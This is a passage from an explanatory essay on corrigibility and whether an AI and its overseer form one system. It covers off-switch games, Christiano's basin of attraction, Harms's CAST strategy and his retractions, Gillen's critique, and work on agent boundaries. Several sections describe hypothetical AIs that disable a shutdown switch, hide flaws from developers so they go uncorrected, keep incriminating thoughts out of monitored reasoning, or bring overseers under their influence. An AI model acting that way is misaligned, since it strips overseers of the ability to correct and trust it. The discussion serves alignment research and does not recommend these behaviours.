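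Suppose the weights in the file example are 38, 23, 22, 21 and 1, which meet Nayebi's conditions if the smallest penalty for a side effect is one half. Waiting for the user scores +1 for deference and running the code at once scores −1, a difference of 76 after weighting. The task payoffs range from −5 to 5, so the assistant always waits. If it can't send messages, always waiting lowers the pair's average payoff from 1.75 to 1. But Nayebi's version of the game lets the assistant send messages, so it can tell the user which code it has, and the user can then choose correctly every time. This raises the average to 2, which is more than the pair could get if the assistant could signal only by waiting or not waiting.

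For a single round, Nayebi proves that the best policy under these weights always defers, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. The result holds whatever each party knows, even if the human is unreliable. The score rewards waiting directly, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. The robot no longer has to work out that deferring is useful, which protects the human from some of its mistakes about her wishes but also means that the car would defer to the toddler.

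Nayebi distinguishes obedience from benefit and proves that neither guarantees the other. Nayebi then adds two assumptions to prove that people gain on average. The first is that the human stops the AI whenever, given what she knows, going ahead is worth less than stopping. The second is that an immediate shutdown is not itself harmful on average.

The extension to many rounds is much weaker. It bounds the chance of a safety failure when the AI has learned its scores imperfectly, and it requires any new agents the AI creates to inherit the same values. In Nayebi's 2026 version, the conditions can hold only for an extremely short-sighted AI. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 8γ/(1 − γ) times the fourth weight, where γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. One of those margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, so γ must be below 1/9. With γ at 0.1,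 the bound over ten rounds multiplies the AI's errors by about 1.1 billion, so it is useful only if those errors are minute.

Nayebi also shows that no algorithm can determine, for every agent an attacker might have altered, whether it will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. In the 2026 version, Nayebi says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models, because developers would still have to find ways to train each score.

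### Where the incentive comes from

All these models put the human and the robot on one team, but the robot defers because the two share a payoff. If only the robot's payoff changed in the first off-switch example, so that it earned 4 whenever the action went ahead, whether or not the action helped the human, the robot would disable the switch, because deferring to a faultless human would earn it only 2.8. An analyst could still draw a boundary around the pair, but the coordinator would no longer have a single payoff to maximize. The analyst would have to invent one, perhaps a weighted sum of the two, and it would be neither party's own objective, just as neither party in the heated room wanted 24.17 degrees.

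If the payoff is shared again, but a sensor replaces the human's decision and cuts the robot's power exactly when the action would harm her, leaving the sensor connected is worth 2.8, the same as deferring to the faultless human. The sensor is an ordinary part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that deferring is never the better choice if the robot treats the human as an ordinary part of the environment, but they also assume that her choice is independent of U. Lightning gives the robot no reason to leave the switch alone, because it strikes whether the action is good or bad, not because it comes from outside the team.

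This incentive doesn't require uncertainty about the human's wishes either. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI that chooses between acting and asking, and includes the off-switch game as a special case. The AI's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, and the main results concern cases where the AI's and the human's interests are suitably aligned, such as when they share a reward.

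Who shares the payoff also matters. The human in the off-switch game both holds the switch and receives the benefit, but a real AI might serve billions of people while only a few hold the switch. Clark considers an AI that is sure of its goal and adds up everyone's welfare. If 100 people out of 8 billion can override it, even the complete loss of their welfare lowers the total by only about one part in 80 million, which would do little to deter the AI from bringing them under its influence. Valuing their corrections would give the AI a further reason not to do so, and that reason wouldn't weaken as the population grew.

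Giving two parties the same payoff takes a great deal of engineering, even though drawing a boundary around them takes none. In Carey's example, the programmers meant the robot to share the human's payoff, but a single sign error made it ignore her.

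## Whether overseer and AI together correct their own errors

In an assistance game, the robot's formula is fixed before play begins, so any error in it remains. Real developers test an AI, find faults and train a new version. If the AI helps them do this, together they might correct early errors, and the developers would not have to get every sign in the formula right the first time.

AI safety researchers call this the basin of attraction around corrigibility. Here, the system in the basin is a series of AI designs. If the basin exists, correction brings the series to its end state, whereas in the resistance argument correction is a disturbance.

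### Christiano's argument

The idea comes from *Corrigibility* (2017) by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He uses the word broadly, for an AI that accepts shutdown and also helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes and stay in control of their resources.

He starts with an AI that tries to act as its overseer would currently prefer. Overseers generally prefer an AI that stops when told to and doesn't mislead them, so this AI behaves that way. It stops because the overseer wants it to, whereas the AI in the off-switch game stops because the request is evidence about something else.

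Rough knowledge of the overseer's preferences is enough for this. An AI can predict that people want a robot to turn off when they press the button long before it understands everything they value. Christiano also thinks that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing the plan, and that a smarter AI will make fewer mistakes about what its overseer would object to. He is much less confident in an AI that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with the overseer. If their goals differ even slightly, the AI and the overseer become adversaries, and he expects the same in an assistance game when the robot has the wrong model.

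Christiano then considers the agents that an AI would itself build. Most agents would rather build agents that share their own preferences, so an AI with distorted preferences will pass the distortion on. A corrigible AI would rather build agents that share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only approximately, but it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Many slightly different starting points therefore lead to the same result, so developers only have to start close enough. Christiano compares the series of designs to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

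Imperfect repair can still keep errors from building up indefinitely. As a hypothetical example, suppose every redesign adds 1 unit of error to the AI's picture of what the overseer wants. Without repairs, an AI that starts with no error is 10 units off after ten redesigns, and its error keeps growing. If each redesign first removes half of the existing error, the same AI never gets more than 2 units off, and one that starts 20 units off is less than 3 units off after five redesigns.

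This matters to Christiano because he hopes to build powerful AIs by combining weaker ones, and their values may drift in the process. He expects the combined AI to notice and manage the drift unless it is large enough to destroy corrigibility.

Christiano calls the picture a simplification. Some small changes would knock an AI out of the ravine, and developers have to arrange its training so that the likely changes don't. An AI that has learned to be corrigible may also fail in unfamiliar situations. His main remedy is adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make the AI misbehave and train it on them.

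### Redesign as an optimizing system

In Flint's terms, the configuration includes the current AI design and the people and tools that produce the next one. The target set consists of designs that already do what the overseer wants. A bug in the training code or a batch of mislabeled data is a perturbation. Finding and fixing the error moves later designs back toward the target set, as subtracting the slope moves the estimate back toward the square root in the square-root program.

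The basin is a property of the overseer and the AI together. The AI may do much of the repair work, but it is trying to satisfy the overseer's preferences and can learn what they are only from the overseer. Without the overseer, the AI would have nothing to check its remaining errors against. Someone who drew the boundary around the AI alone would see a machine that yields to outside influence, but not where that influence leads it.

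An AI can go wrong in many ways, and a basin in the full sense would have to pull it back from every one. Some researchers think that the more ways there are, the less likely a broad basin is. Others reply that a single mechanism could cover them all, since an AI that helps people find its faults will help whatever the fault is. That reply works only for faults that someone can recognize and that leave the AI able and willing to help.

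### An AI with no other goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the idea into a strategy called "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST) in *0. CAST* (2024). Harms would train an AI to have only the goal of keeping its overseer able to understand and correct it. The AI would do everything else, from fetching coffee to designing a drug, only because the overseer had asked.

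Harms considers corrigibility nearly unique among useful goals because it gives an AI no reason to protect its current goal. An AI that wants 60% paperclips and 40% staples does not want to become one that wants only paperclips, but an almost corrigible AI should help its developers make it more corrigible.

Any second goal weakens this effect. If developers train an AI to be both corrigible and ethical, it may learn a mistaken version of ethics and deceive them to protect that version. For a similar reason, Harms disagrees with Christiano's claim that corrigibility will emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences. Suppose such an AI overestimates how much happiness matters to people. It has a reason to report this flaw, but it also has a reason to hide it, because its developers would fix a reported flaw, and by the AI's mistaken standard that would leave the people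 it serves worse off.

Under this strategy, developers first train the AI on examples of corrigible behavior, then expose it to less familiar tasks and add each failure to the training data. They make it more intelligent only in small steps. Later the AI helps with this process, perhaps by proposing tests for a copy of itself that doesn't know about them.

Commenting under the name Raelifin, Harms granted that CAST does not by itself solve the standard problems of training, such as badly specified rewards and goals that generalize wrongly. Harms hoped that an AI close to corrigible would cooperate with people fixing those problems.

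Other forces may push an AI away from corrigibility. An AI that learns to be competent will learn to protect itself from damage, and even a corrigible AI should shelter its circuits from an electromagnetic pulse. The habit could extend to protecting itself from its developers. Harms wrote in 2024 that he didn't know which force would be stronger. The overseer's own corrections could also push the AI out of the basin. If raters score flattery slightly above candor, each round of training will make the AI a little less corrigible.

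### The ship on the lake

Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025) accepts that developers and a cooperative AI can fix many faults. Gillen, another alignment researcher, expects that once they have fixed every fault their tests reveal, they will have nothing left to work on, even though the most important faults remain.

He compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship when the builder can test it only on a lake. The customer needs a ship that will survive a storm in mid-ocean after ten years of wear. Tests on the lake will expose leaks, drag and poor handling under load, and the builder can fix these one by one until the ship passes every test. But most of the difficulty lies in the differences between the lake and the ocean, and a ship fixed only for the problems found on the lake would sink at sea. The builder also has to estimate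 the greatest stress that waves can cause, work out how strong each part must be, and allow for salt, sea life and careless crews.

An AI may be tested in a laboratory, where it has little control and has not thought much about itself. Some faults may appear only later, after it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval and considered at length why it does what it does. Gillen compares such faults to changes in people. A child may acquire habits that please parents and teachers, then drop them as an adult after thinking them over. Someone may consult an imagined mentor only on subjects where the mentor knows more, and so consult the mentor less as they learn. An AI that deferred to its overseer in that way would pass every test until it knew more than the overseer. Yudkowsky raises a similar objection to assistance games.

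Gillen thinks machine learning makes the problem worse. The easiest way to remove bad behavior is to train against examples of it, but when the behavior goes away, nobody knows whether the training removed its cause or taught the AI to pass the test.

A process of repeated correction can converge and still leave the worst faults in place. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI has 100 faults, of which tests can detect 90, and that in each round the developers repair half of the detectable faults that remain. The 90 fall to 45, 22.5, 11.3, 5.6 and 2.8, so after five rounds about 3 detectable faults and all 10 hidden ones remain. More rounds would bring the total closer to 10, the number of hidden faults.

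Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption. In the second row, one repair in five hides the fault from the tests instead of fixing it. In the third, with the AI's help, a fifth of the hidden faults become detectable each round.

| Assumption | Detectable faults after five rounds | Hidden faults after five rounds | Hidden faults in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs work, and hidden faults stay hidden | 3 | 10 | 10 |
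| One repair in five only hides the fault | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| The AI helps to expose hidden faults | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Developers who looked only at their test results could not tell the first two rows apart, because in both cases they would see 90 faults fall to 3. The third row has the worst test results after five rounds and the fewest faults overall.

Christiano and Harms need something like the third row. Gillen doubts that the AI can supply it, because before the storm the AI, much like the researchers, has to guess how it will change. To remove the hidden faults in advance, it would have to invent a better-understood way of building AIs, a far bigger job than suggesting small adjustments to the existing one.

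Gillen also answers the counterargument that every fault repaired must improve the odds. He agrees, but thinks the gains soon level off, so developers should estimate the risk that will remain and decide whether it is acceptable before they start.

Another proposal is to take the AI through the changes slowly, testing and retraining it throughout. A commenter on Gillen's essay similarly suggested that the ship could go to sea for half an hour on a calm day and come back for inspection. Cautious engineers do extend their experience this way, which weakens the contrast between lake and ocean. Gillen replies that people don't yet have the theory to extrapolate from safe tests to unsafe conditions. An AI, unlike a ship, may also know that it is being inspected. If it discovers during the changes that it would rather not be corrigible, it may by then be clever enough to hide this.

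Developers could monitor the AI's written reasoning for that discovery, but Gillen expects this to help less than it seems to. An AI's reasoning may contain no trace of a fault until the AI notices it, just as a person doesn't think about a habit they will later reject until they notice it. He also argues that a model able to plan a paragraph before writing it could consider the consequences of writing down a thought.

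Other commenters suggested that an AI just starting to notice a problem might still be corrigible enough to report it. Gillen accepted that this could happen, for example if the AI only gradually realized how much less its overseer knew, but he thinks most such realizations would be sudden. The commenters pointed out that people often take years to change a habit or leave a religion, and he called the religious case a decent analogy. If an AI's doubts developed that slowly, its overseer would have time to act on them.

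Gillen considers this way of developing AI nearly certain to fail. He estimated this by listing changes to an AI's design that tests would miss and that would matter later, then judging how likely each one was. He acknowledges that a search for flaws can turn up too many implausible ones, and that anchoring on the intended design can hide real ones. His argument gives good reason to expect some hidden faults but much weaker support for a numerical estimate, since nobody has measured what share of an advanced AI's faults tests would miss.

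Gillen objects to using trial and error on corrigibility itself, not to every form of corrigibility. In an older version, which he credits to Yudkowsky, designers would use theory to build an AI that understands it may be flawed and never loses this understanding. They would have to get that one property right in advance, and could then improve the rest by trial and error. If engineers use trial and error on corrigibility too, the one good outcome he foresees is that they, or their AIs, will realize they can't find the remaining faults and stop to develop designs that people can understand.

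### What Harms withdrew

Gillen had been making this case in conversation before he published it, and Harms was one of the people he persuaded. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), published in mid-November, Harms still argued that corrigibility solves part of the problem, while Gillen thought it hardly helped. Five days later, Harms published a list of flaws in his own work and added warnings to the original essays.

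The first flaw was in Harms's formula for a person's power, which he wanted an AI to be able to maximize. The formula draws two sets of values at random, one that the person really holds and one for judging outcomes. It uses the judging values to score the outcome when the person acts on those values, then subtracts the score when the person acts on their real ones. A large difference was supposed to mean that the person's actions control what happens.

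Suppose people are equally likely to prefer apples or pears. They rate the fruit they prefer at 1, the other fruit at 0 and a ruined world at −10. An obedient AI provides whichever fruit the person asks for. It scores 0 when the two sets of values match and 1 − 0 = 1 when they differ, for an average of 0.5. A second AI can tell which fruit the person likes. If the person asks for the other one, it provides what they asked for, and otherwise it ruins the world. It scores 0 when the sets match, because the world is ruined on both sides of the subtraction, and 1 − (−10) = 11 when they differ, for an average of 5.5. Real people ask for the fruit they like, so the AI with the higher score would ruin the world.

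As in Carey's game, a minus sign caused the damage. Harms considered dropping the subtraction, but without it an AI might gather power for itself whenever the person's wishes were unclear. He recommended discarding the formula and noted that none of the other researchers who read his work seemed to have caught the error.

He also withdrew his confidence in the picture of a basin, which treats designs as close together if they are about equally corrigible. For developers, however, two designs are close if a small change to the software turns one into the other. Suppose that neural networks can become almost corrigible but never completely so. Such a network would be nearly as corrigible as the target, but it may still be very far from it in development terms, because the developers would need a new kind of machine. A change that big could take them out of the basin. One reader replied that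 developers who make a big change need only be careful to land in the basin again. But to do that they must be able to tell whether they have landed in it, and Gillen thinks they can't.

In his third retraction, which concerned feedback, Harms says he now expects developers to run out of visible flaws to fix long before an AI is corrigible enough to withstand new conditions, unless they have a good theory of how minds work. He compares them to a mechanic who stops an engine's grinding noise without knowing whether the underlying fault is fixed. The mechanic can find out by driving the car, but developers can't safely test a very powerful AI by using it.

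Harms still thinks that if people insist on building such an AI, corrigibility is the best target, because a near miss might be recoverable. A reviewer of *0. CAST* went further, arguing that the feedback problem is a criticism of current training methods and not of the target. This is partly fair, since Harms always meant CAST to work with any training method. But his case also relied on the basin to make imperfect methods good enough, and he has largely given up that claim.

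### Whether the pair would reach the right values

AI safety writer Wei Dai raised a different doubt in April 2022. Even if the repairs work and the series of designs arrives at an AI that serves its overseer faithfully, the overseer may still be wrong about what matters. People can give too much weight to the ideology of their time, refuse to listen to arguments against their moral beliefs, or make innocent mistakes in situations that nobody has faced before. If people can be mistaken about their own values, Dai argued, then the overseer and the AI together form an agent with a distorted version of the overseer's true values.

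Moving the overseer inside the boundary brings the overseer's errors inside too, and the two need some way to correct them. Dai raised a dilemma for Christiano. A corrigible AI may help people reach a bad outcome unless there is a broad basin of attraction around human values. But if there is such a basin, an AI that learned those values only roughly might also converge on them, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage over teaching an AI human values directly.

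The philosopher and AI researcher Abram Demski guessed that a basin around human values exists if people are careful enough. He thought good principles of reasoning tend to expose their own mistakes, so a system that began with roughly sound ones could remove errors faster than it added them. He expected the basin to be very wide in some directions and very narrow in others. Dai doubted that people would be careful, because by his generous estimate only the equivalent of three people worked full-time on the philosophical questions involved.

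Another researcher defended corrigibility as a way to avoid making mistakes permanent. An overseer with a corrigible AI can change course later, but an AI that acts on its best guess about human values may lock in that guess forever. Dai objected that an overseer who won't listen to criticism can make a mistake permanent too. If an AI had learned to dismiss criticism from people's example, Dai argued, somebody might at least examine what it had learned and see the danger.

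A further reply questioned whether people have "true values" at all unless careful reflection tends to lead them to the same place. If it doesn't, there may be no definite values for the overseer and AI to miss. That would remove one side of Dai's dilemma, though it might not comfort people who regretted where they had ended up.

A later reply addressed the boundary most directly. In ordinary self-improvement, each AI takes its values from the one before, so a copying error passes to later versions, whereas each new version in a series of corrigible AIs consults the same overseer again. The commenter argued that this difference remains wherever one draws the agent's boundary, and that it would be strange if every version studied the overseer and made the same mistake.

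This is a good answer to the worry about copying errors, but it assumes that the overseer stays much the same while the AIs change. The human who got used to the heated room, for example, came to prefer the AI's setting. An overseer whose values drifted this way would approve each new version, and each version's reports that it was doing what the overseer wanted would be correct.

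## The case that the boundary is only a choice of description

Dai's last critic pointed to a difference that remains wherever one draws the boundary. Some theorists doubt that the boundary corresponds to anything in the world. In their view, an analyst who puts the overseer inside the system and one who leaves her outside don't disagree about any fact.

### The mechanic's arm

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out to explain how a brain that works like a machine can learn to behave better. He treated an animal and its surroundings as one system, because each acts on the other. When a kitten moves towards a fire, it feels more heat, and the heat changes how it moves next.

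Ashby argued that the line between an organism and its environment is partly a matter of convention. When a mechanic with an artificial arm is trying to repair an engine, one can count the arm as part of the man or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. A sculptor's chisel can also be counted either way, and so can the bones in the sculptor's arm, since they are part of the surroundings of the nervous system that moves them. A child has to learn to chew bread without biting its tongue, so bread and tongue are both part of the environment of the child's cerebral cortex. Ashby was even willing to treat one group of neurons in the cortex as the environment of another.

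We can describe an overseer who checks an AI's drafts either as part of the system that produces them or as another obstacle the drafts have to get past.

Ashby set limits on this freedom. He wrote that the line between organism and environment is anatomically unique and obvious, and becomes vague only if one looks at functions and ignores anatomy. He considered his unusual divisions harmless because he always studied the whole system and divided it only for convenience. Engineers often can't treat the division as a mere convenience, since they may redesign the AI or move it to another workplace while the people stay behind. Ashby also warned against attributing a property of the whole system to the nervous system without examining what each part contributes. A hospital's doctors and AI may together make few mistakes while the AI alone makes many that the doctors catch.

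### Livers, planets and dummy dimensions

Flint offers a more recent version of this view by refusing to say which part of a system does the optimizing. Besides the liver and the orbiting planet, *The ground of optimization* gives the example of a car's fuel pump. The car won't move without the pump, but it would be odd to call the pump the part that really moves the car.

It is similarly hard to identify the optimizer inside a tree. The tree's DNA seems a good candidate, because it stays the same throughout the tree's life and tiny changes to it can disable the tree. But DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and the cell needs the rest of the tree to supply energy and water. Flint would rather drop the concept of an optimizer here, though he still finds it useful for designing machines.

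Filan replied that a liver is clearly an optimizer, because it reliably performs its tasks in the body, but that it doesn't optimize its owner's income. This is a good reply because we can still ask whether a particular part keeps a quantity near a target, even though asking which part of a person is "the" optimizer may be as empty as asking which body does the orbiting. Likewise, we can ask whether the result follows the human's wishes even though there may be no answer to whether the human or the AI is really in charge.

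Another comment under Flint's essay challenges attempts to measure how strongly a system optimizes. A natural measure is how many times larger the basin is than the target set. The commenter pointed out that an analyst can inflate this number by adding dummy dimensions, which are extra variables that the system always resets to zero.

Suppose the heated room also contains 100 lamps, which a timer switches off every minute. The lamps can start in any of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations, but they always end up off. Including them in the system makes the basin about 10³⁰ times larger without enlarging the target set, although the room controls its temperature no better than before. Flint's requirement that configurations be physical rules out purely mathematical dimensions, but not the lamps.

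The commenter suggested choosing the simplest description, but expected observers with different starting assumptions to disagree about which description is simplest. The objection therefore rules out any single score of this kind. It doesn't affect narrower questions, such as whether the temperature recovers after somebody opens a window.

### Four properties of an agent

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the most general argument of this sort. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that it can be measured only relative to a frame. Their account, taken largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, gives an agent four properties, and the frame has to supply something for each.

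| Property | What it requires | What the frame supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The system is separate from its surroundings | A boundary |
| Source of action | The system's actions originate within it | A choice of causal variables |
| Normativity | The system has goals or norms | A rule for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones |
| Adaptivity | The system adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of its goals | A class of changes that count as adapting |

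They illustrate individuality with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which is much like Ashby's chisel. They illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird that flaps its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. The bird seems to be the source of its movement and the wall doesn't, but the answer given by the known method for deciding such cases depends on which variables the analyst includes in the causal model.

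Goals are even harder to identify, because some goal fits any behavior. A rock's behavior, for example, fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything fits whatever a system does, because it makes no action better than another. Researchers who infer goals from behavior therefore add a principle of their own, such as a preference for simple explanations.

Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. An AI that heats a room to the temperature shown on a dial adapts in the sense that it responds when somebody turns the dial, but not in the sense of changing the rule it follows.

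Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame, and they call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary. They say their argument is philosophical. They give no formal proof or mathematical definition of a frame, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

Their supporting claims are also weaker than their conclusion, which covers every measurement of agency. For the source of action, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables sometimes give opposite answers. All plausible frames could still agree about other systems. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also ask which principles for choosing one are defensible, and they mention predictive and explanatory power as a possibility. If some such principle is right, some frames are better than others.

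### What changes when the line moves

For the claim about boundaries, Abel and colleagues draw on the computer scientist Nan Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019), which considers a program that learns to play Atari games. A preliminary step shrinks the screen image, and a neural network estimates the action values from the smaller image. An analyst can assign the shrinking step to the environment or to the agent. The boundary can even run through the network, with its early layers in the environment and only its last few in the agent.

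The choice affects the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation when it is filled in with the program's estimates. In Jiang's smallest example, the program meets situations A and B equally often. Its only possible action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. Each run lasts one step, so the Bellman error is the gap between the estimate and the average reward. The program can't tell A from B and estimates 0.5 for both.

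If the environment ends before the step that blurs A and B together, it has two states, and the estimate is off by 0.5 in each. If the environment includes that step, it has one state with a random reward that averages 0.5, and the error is zero. Given these errors, a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least −0.5 under the first description and at least 0.5 under the second, although the program earns 0.5 under both.

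The optimal policy and its value also depend on where the line is drawn, but Jiang notes that a given policy earns the same average reward from the game's usual starting points wherever the line falls, and that the algorithm behaves the same way. Anyone can estimate the average reward by running the policy and averaging the scores, and the algorithm's behavior stays the same because redrawing the line doesn't change the code. But nobody can learn the Bellman error of a single estimate from ordinary play, however much data they collect, because the same data fit both descriptions.

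This is consistent with the case of the delivery robot, which changed its route when the designer recorded each stop as a fact of the environment, because that designer edited the log from which the robot learned. People call both changes "moving the boundary", but Jiang changes only the description of the system and leaves the program and its data alone.

Jiang also shows that learning by copying a teacher can fail when the teacher and the learner have different boundaries. In a simplified version of his example, a game ends with a coin toss, and the player wins by naming the side that lands up. Good play beforehand makes heads more likely. A learner that can't see the coin should play well and then call heads. An expert who can see the coin wins every time, so the expert has no reason to play well beforehand, and a learner that copies the expert's early moves may gain nothing. An AI that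 copies an overseer who knows more than it does could have the same problem.

### Speeds and collisions

Something can depend on the frame without being arbitrary. Suppose an observer at the roadside measures one car traveling at 30 metres a second and another, 100 metres ahead in the same lane, at 20. Someone in the slower car would measure their speeds as 10 and 0. Speed depends on the frame, but each car has only one speed in any given frame, and a simple rule converts between frames. Whether the cars collide doesn't depend on the frame, so both observers will predict a collision in ten seconds if nobody brakes.

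Ashby treats stability in the same way. A square card balanced on one edge is stable against a push along the edge and unstable against a push at right angles to it, so one can't say whether the card is stable without specifying the direction of the push. But Ashby notes that his definition always gives a unique answer once the analyst has specified the starting state, the path that follows from it and the region to consider.

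The researcher who questioned Flint's satellite example also described something like the collision. Flint's capped bottle failed his test partly because his basin included only arrangements with all the water inside. If the cap instead let water molecules in but not out, and the bottle stood in a sealed room with some water vapor in the air, all the water would eventually end up in the bottle. This bottle is an optimizing system if the basin includes arrangements with water elsewhere in the room, but not under Flint's narrower basin. With an ordinary cap, no choice of basin makes the bottle an optimizing system, so the difference between the two caps does not depend on the description.

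Even the orbit example contains a fact of this kind. A planet and its star both circle their common center of mass, and a star a thousand times as heavy as the planet moves in a circle a thousandth the size. Astronomers can say how much each moves the other, though not which one "does" the orbiting. The sensitivity to the overseer is a similar quantity, since it was the same whether the human was counted inside or outside the heated room's system.

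This reply doesn't refute Abel and colleagues, because physicists have a rule for converting speeds between frames and nobody has yet supplied one for agency. But it does show that a property can depend on a frame without being arbitrary.

### Notebooks, pencils and overseers

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about the boundary of the mind. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) propose to settle it by function. They count a process outside the head as thinking if it does a job that would count as thinking inside the head.

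Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who does not have the disease, remembers the address and does the same. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers say that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They are choosing a frame by its explanatory power, since someone who treated the notebook as outside Otto's mind would have to mention it in every explanation of his actions, which they consider pointlessly complex.

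Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, answer with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse defenders of the extended mind of inferring that one thing is part of another merely because the two interact closely. They point out that the neurons leading to a muscle are coupled to it but aren't part of it. They want a theory of what makes a process cognitive, though they admit that psychology has no well-established one.

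The joke works best against people who rely on coupling alone. Clark and Chalmers also require the notebook to do the same job as memory, but whether it does depends on how finely we describe the job. "Storing addresses" covers a telephone directory as well as a memory, while "storing addresses as neurons do" excludes everything but brains. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, argues that arguments from function either count too much as part of the mind or end in a stalemate over the right level of detail.

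For example, the two positions lead to different results for an AI that writes a charity's appeal letter. The AI can produce drafts A, B, C and D, which it ranks from best to worst in that order. The overseer ranks them in reverse and finds A unacceptable. If she only approves or rejects outputs, the AI submits A, she rejects it, the AI submits B and she accepts it. If she sets the AI's goals, it adopts her ranking and writes D.

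Both kinds of overseer belong to the system by the test of function. Many programs search by proposing candidates and discarding those that fail a check, so a component that did the approver's job would count as part of the program. A component that stored the program's goals would count too. The test therefore does not capture the difference in the overseers' influence. The charity still sends B if the approver comes to prefer C to D, but it sends C if the overseer who sets the goals does.

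The coupling objection also applies to both overseers. The charity needs the approver's consent to send a letter, but it needs electricity too. The overseer who sets the goals may have no influence if the AI copied her ranking a year ago and hasn't checked it since. Finding out requires checking whether the letter changes when her ranking does. Even if it does, Adams and Aizawa could deny that she is part of the AI, since neurons control a muscle without being part of it. The disagreement is then about words, because the charity sends the letter she wants in either case.

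The extended mind view also has the odd result that an AI becomes part of its overseer's mind just when she stops overseeing it. Adams and Aizawa quote Andy Clark's conditions for including an outside resource in a person's mind. The resource must be reliably available and easy to use, and the person must accept what it provides more or less automatically, unlike other people's opinions. An approver who always has the AI at hand and signs its letters without reading them meets these conditions, but one who reads every letter critically fails the last, because she treats the AI's work like another person's opinion.

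### What a better criterion would need

With a non-arbitrary criterion, analysts who draw the boundary in different places would get the same answer or have a rule for converting one answer into the other. For example, adding a panel of lamps to the description should not change the answer.

It would also have to rely on things people can measure. A record of normal operation won't always be enough, because people can't use it to detect an AI that copied the overseer's ranking once and never checked it again.

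The criterion should distinguish an overseer who is merely necessary, like the liver or the power supply, from one whose wishes affect the result. It should also allow for degrees of influence, because the approver did get the charity to send B instead of A, although she had no say among the drafts she found acceptable. It can't take her wishes as given if the AI helped form them. And it should allow for systems, such as Flint's tree, in which no part does the optimizing.

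## Tests based on control and information flow

Researchers who want a less arbitrary boundary have looked mainly at control and information. They test for control by changing how one part of a system behaves and seeing whether another part adjusts. They measure information by calculating how much the state of one part reveals about the state of another. An overseer can score high on one measure and low on the other.

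### Behavior that depends on its consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. A firm is an agent by this definition because it will change its price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't adapt if somebody widens the pipe, so it isn't an agent.

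Flint's definition does not specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent, and Kenton and colleagues doubt that ease of redirection can identify it, because a change to almost any part will alter the outcome. A thermostat alone fails their own test, because if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known that the heater would cool. A trained AI that no longer learns usually fails too, while the training process that produced it passes.

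All the AIs in the heated room follow fixed rules, so they also fail this test. That includes the AI that keeps a running total, which brings the room to 25 degrees whatever the human prefers. A machine can resist an overseer completely without being an agent in this sense, but such a machine can't find a new way to resist when the old one stops working.

### Mechanised causal graphs

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into an experiment by imagining a mouse on the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has time to learn this, the probabilities swap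 and the mouse goes left.

An ordinary causal graph of this scene has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. A mechanised causal graph adds a mechanism for each variable, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

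The experimenter then looks for arrows between mechanisms by changing one, holding all but one of the others fixed, and checking whether the remaining one responds. The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese. These arrows run backwards, from the consequences of a choice to the rule behind it. They appear only if the mouse can learn about the change before settling on its rule, since an unexpected change on a single trial comes too late to affect the rule.

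Two further checks identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter delivers the cheese in a way that doesn't depend on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, its decision rule stops responding to the cheese too, which shows that it had responded because of what its choice could achieve. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow "terminal" if it remains when the experimenter cuts off the later effects of the variable it starts from, but disappears when the choice has no effects. A terminal arrow runs from a goal to a decision, and all the goals and decisions that such arrows connect belong to one agent.

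### An override from both sides

Kenton and colleagues apply the method to an AI whose actions a human can override. In their graph, an arrow runs from the human's rule for overriding to the AI's decision rule, because an AI that ignored what it knew about overrides would generally do worse.

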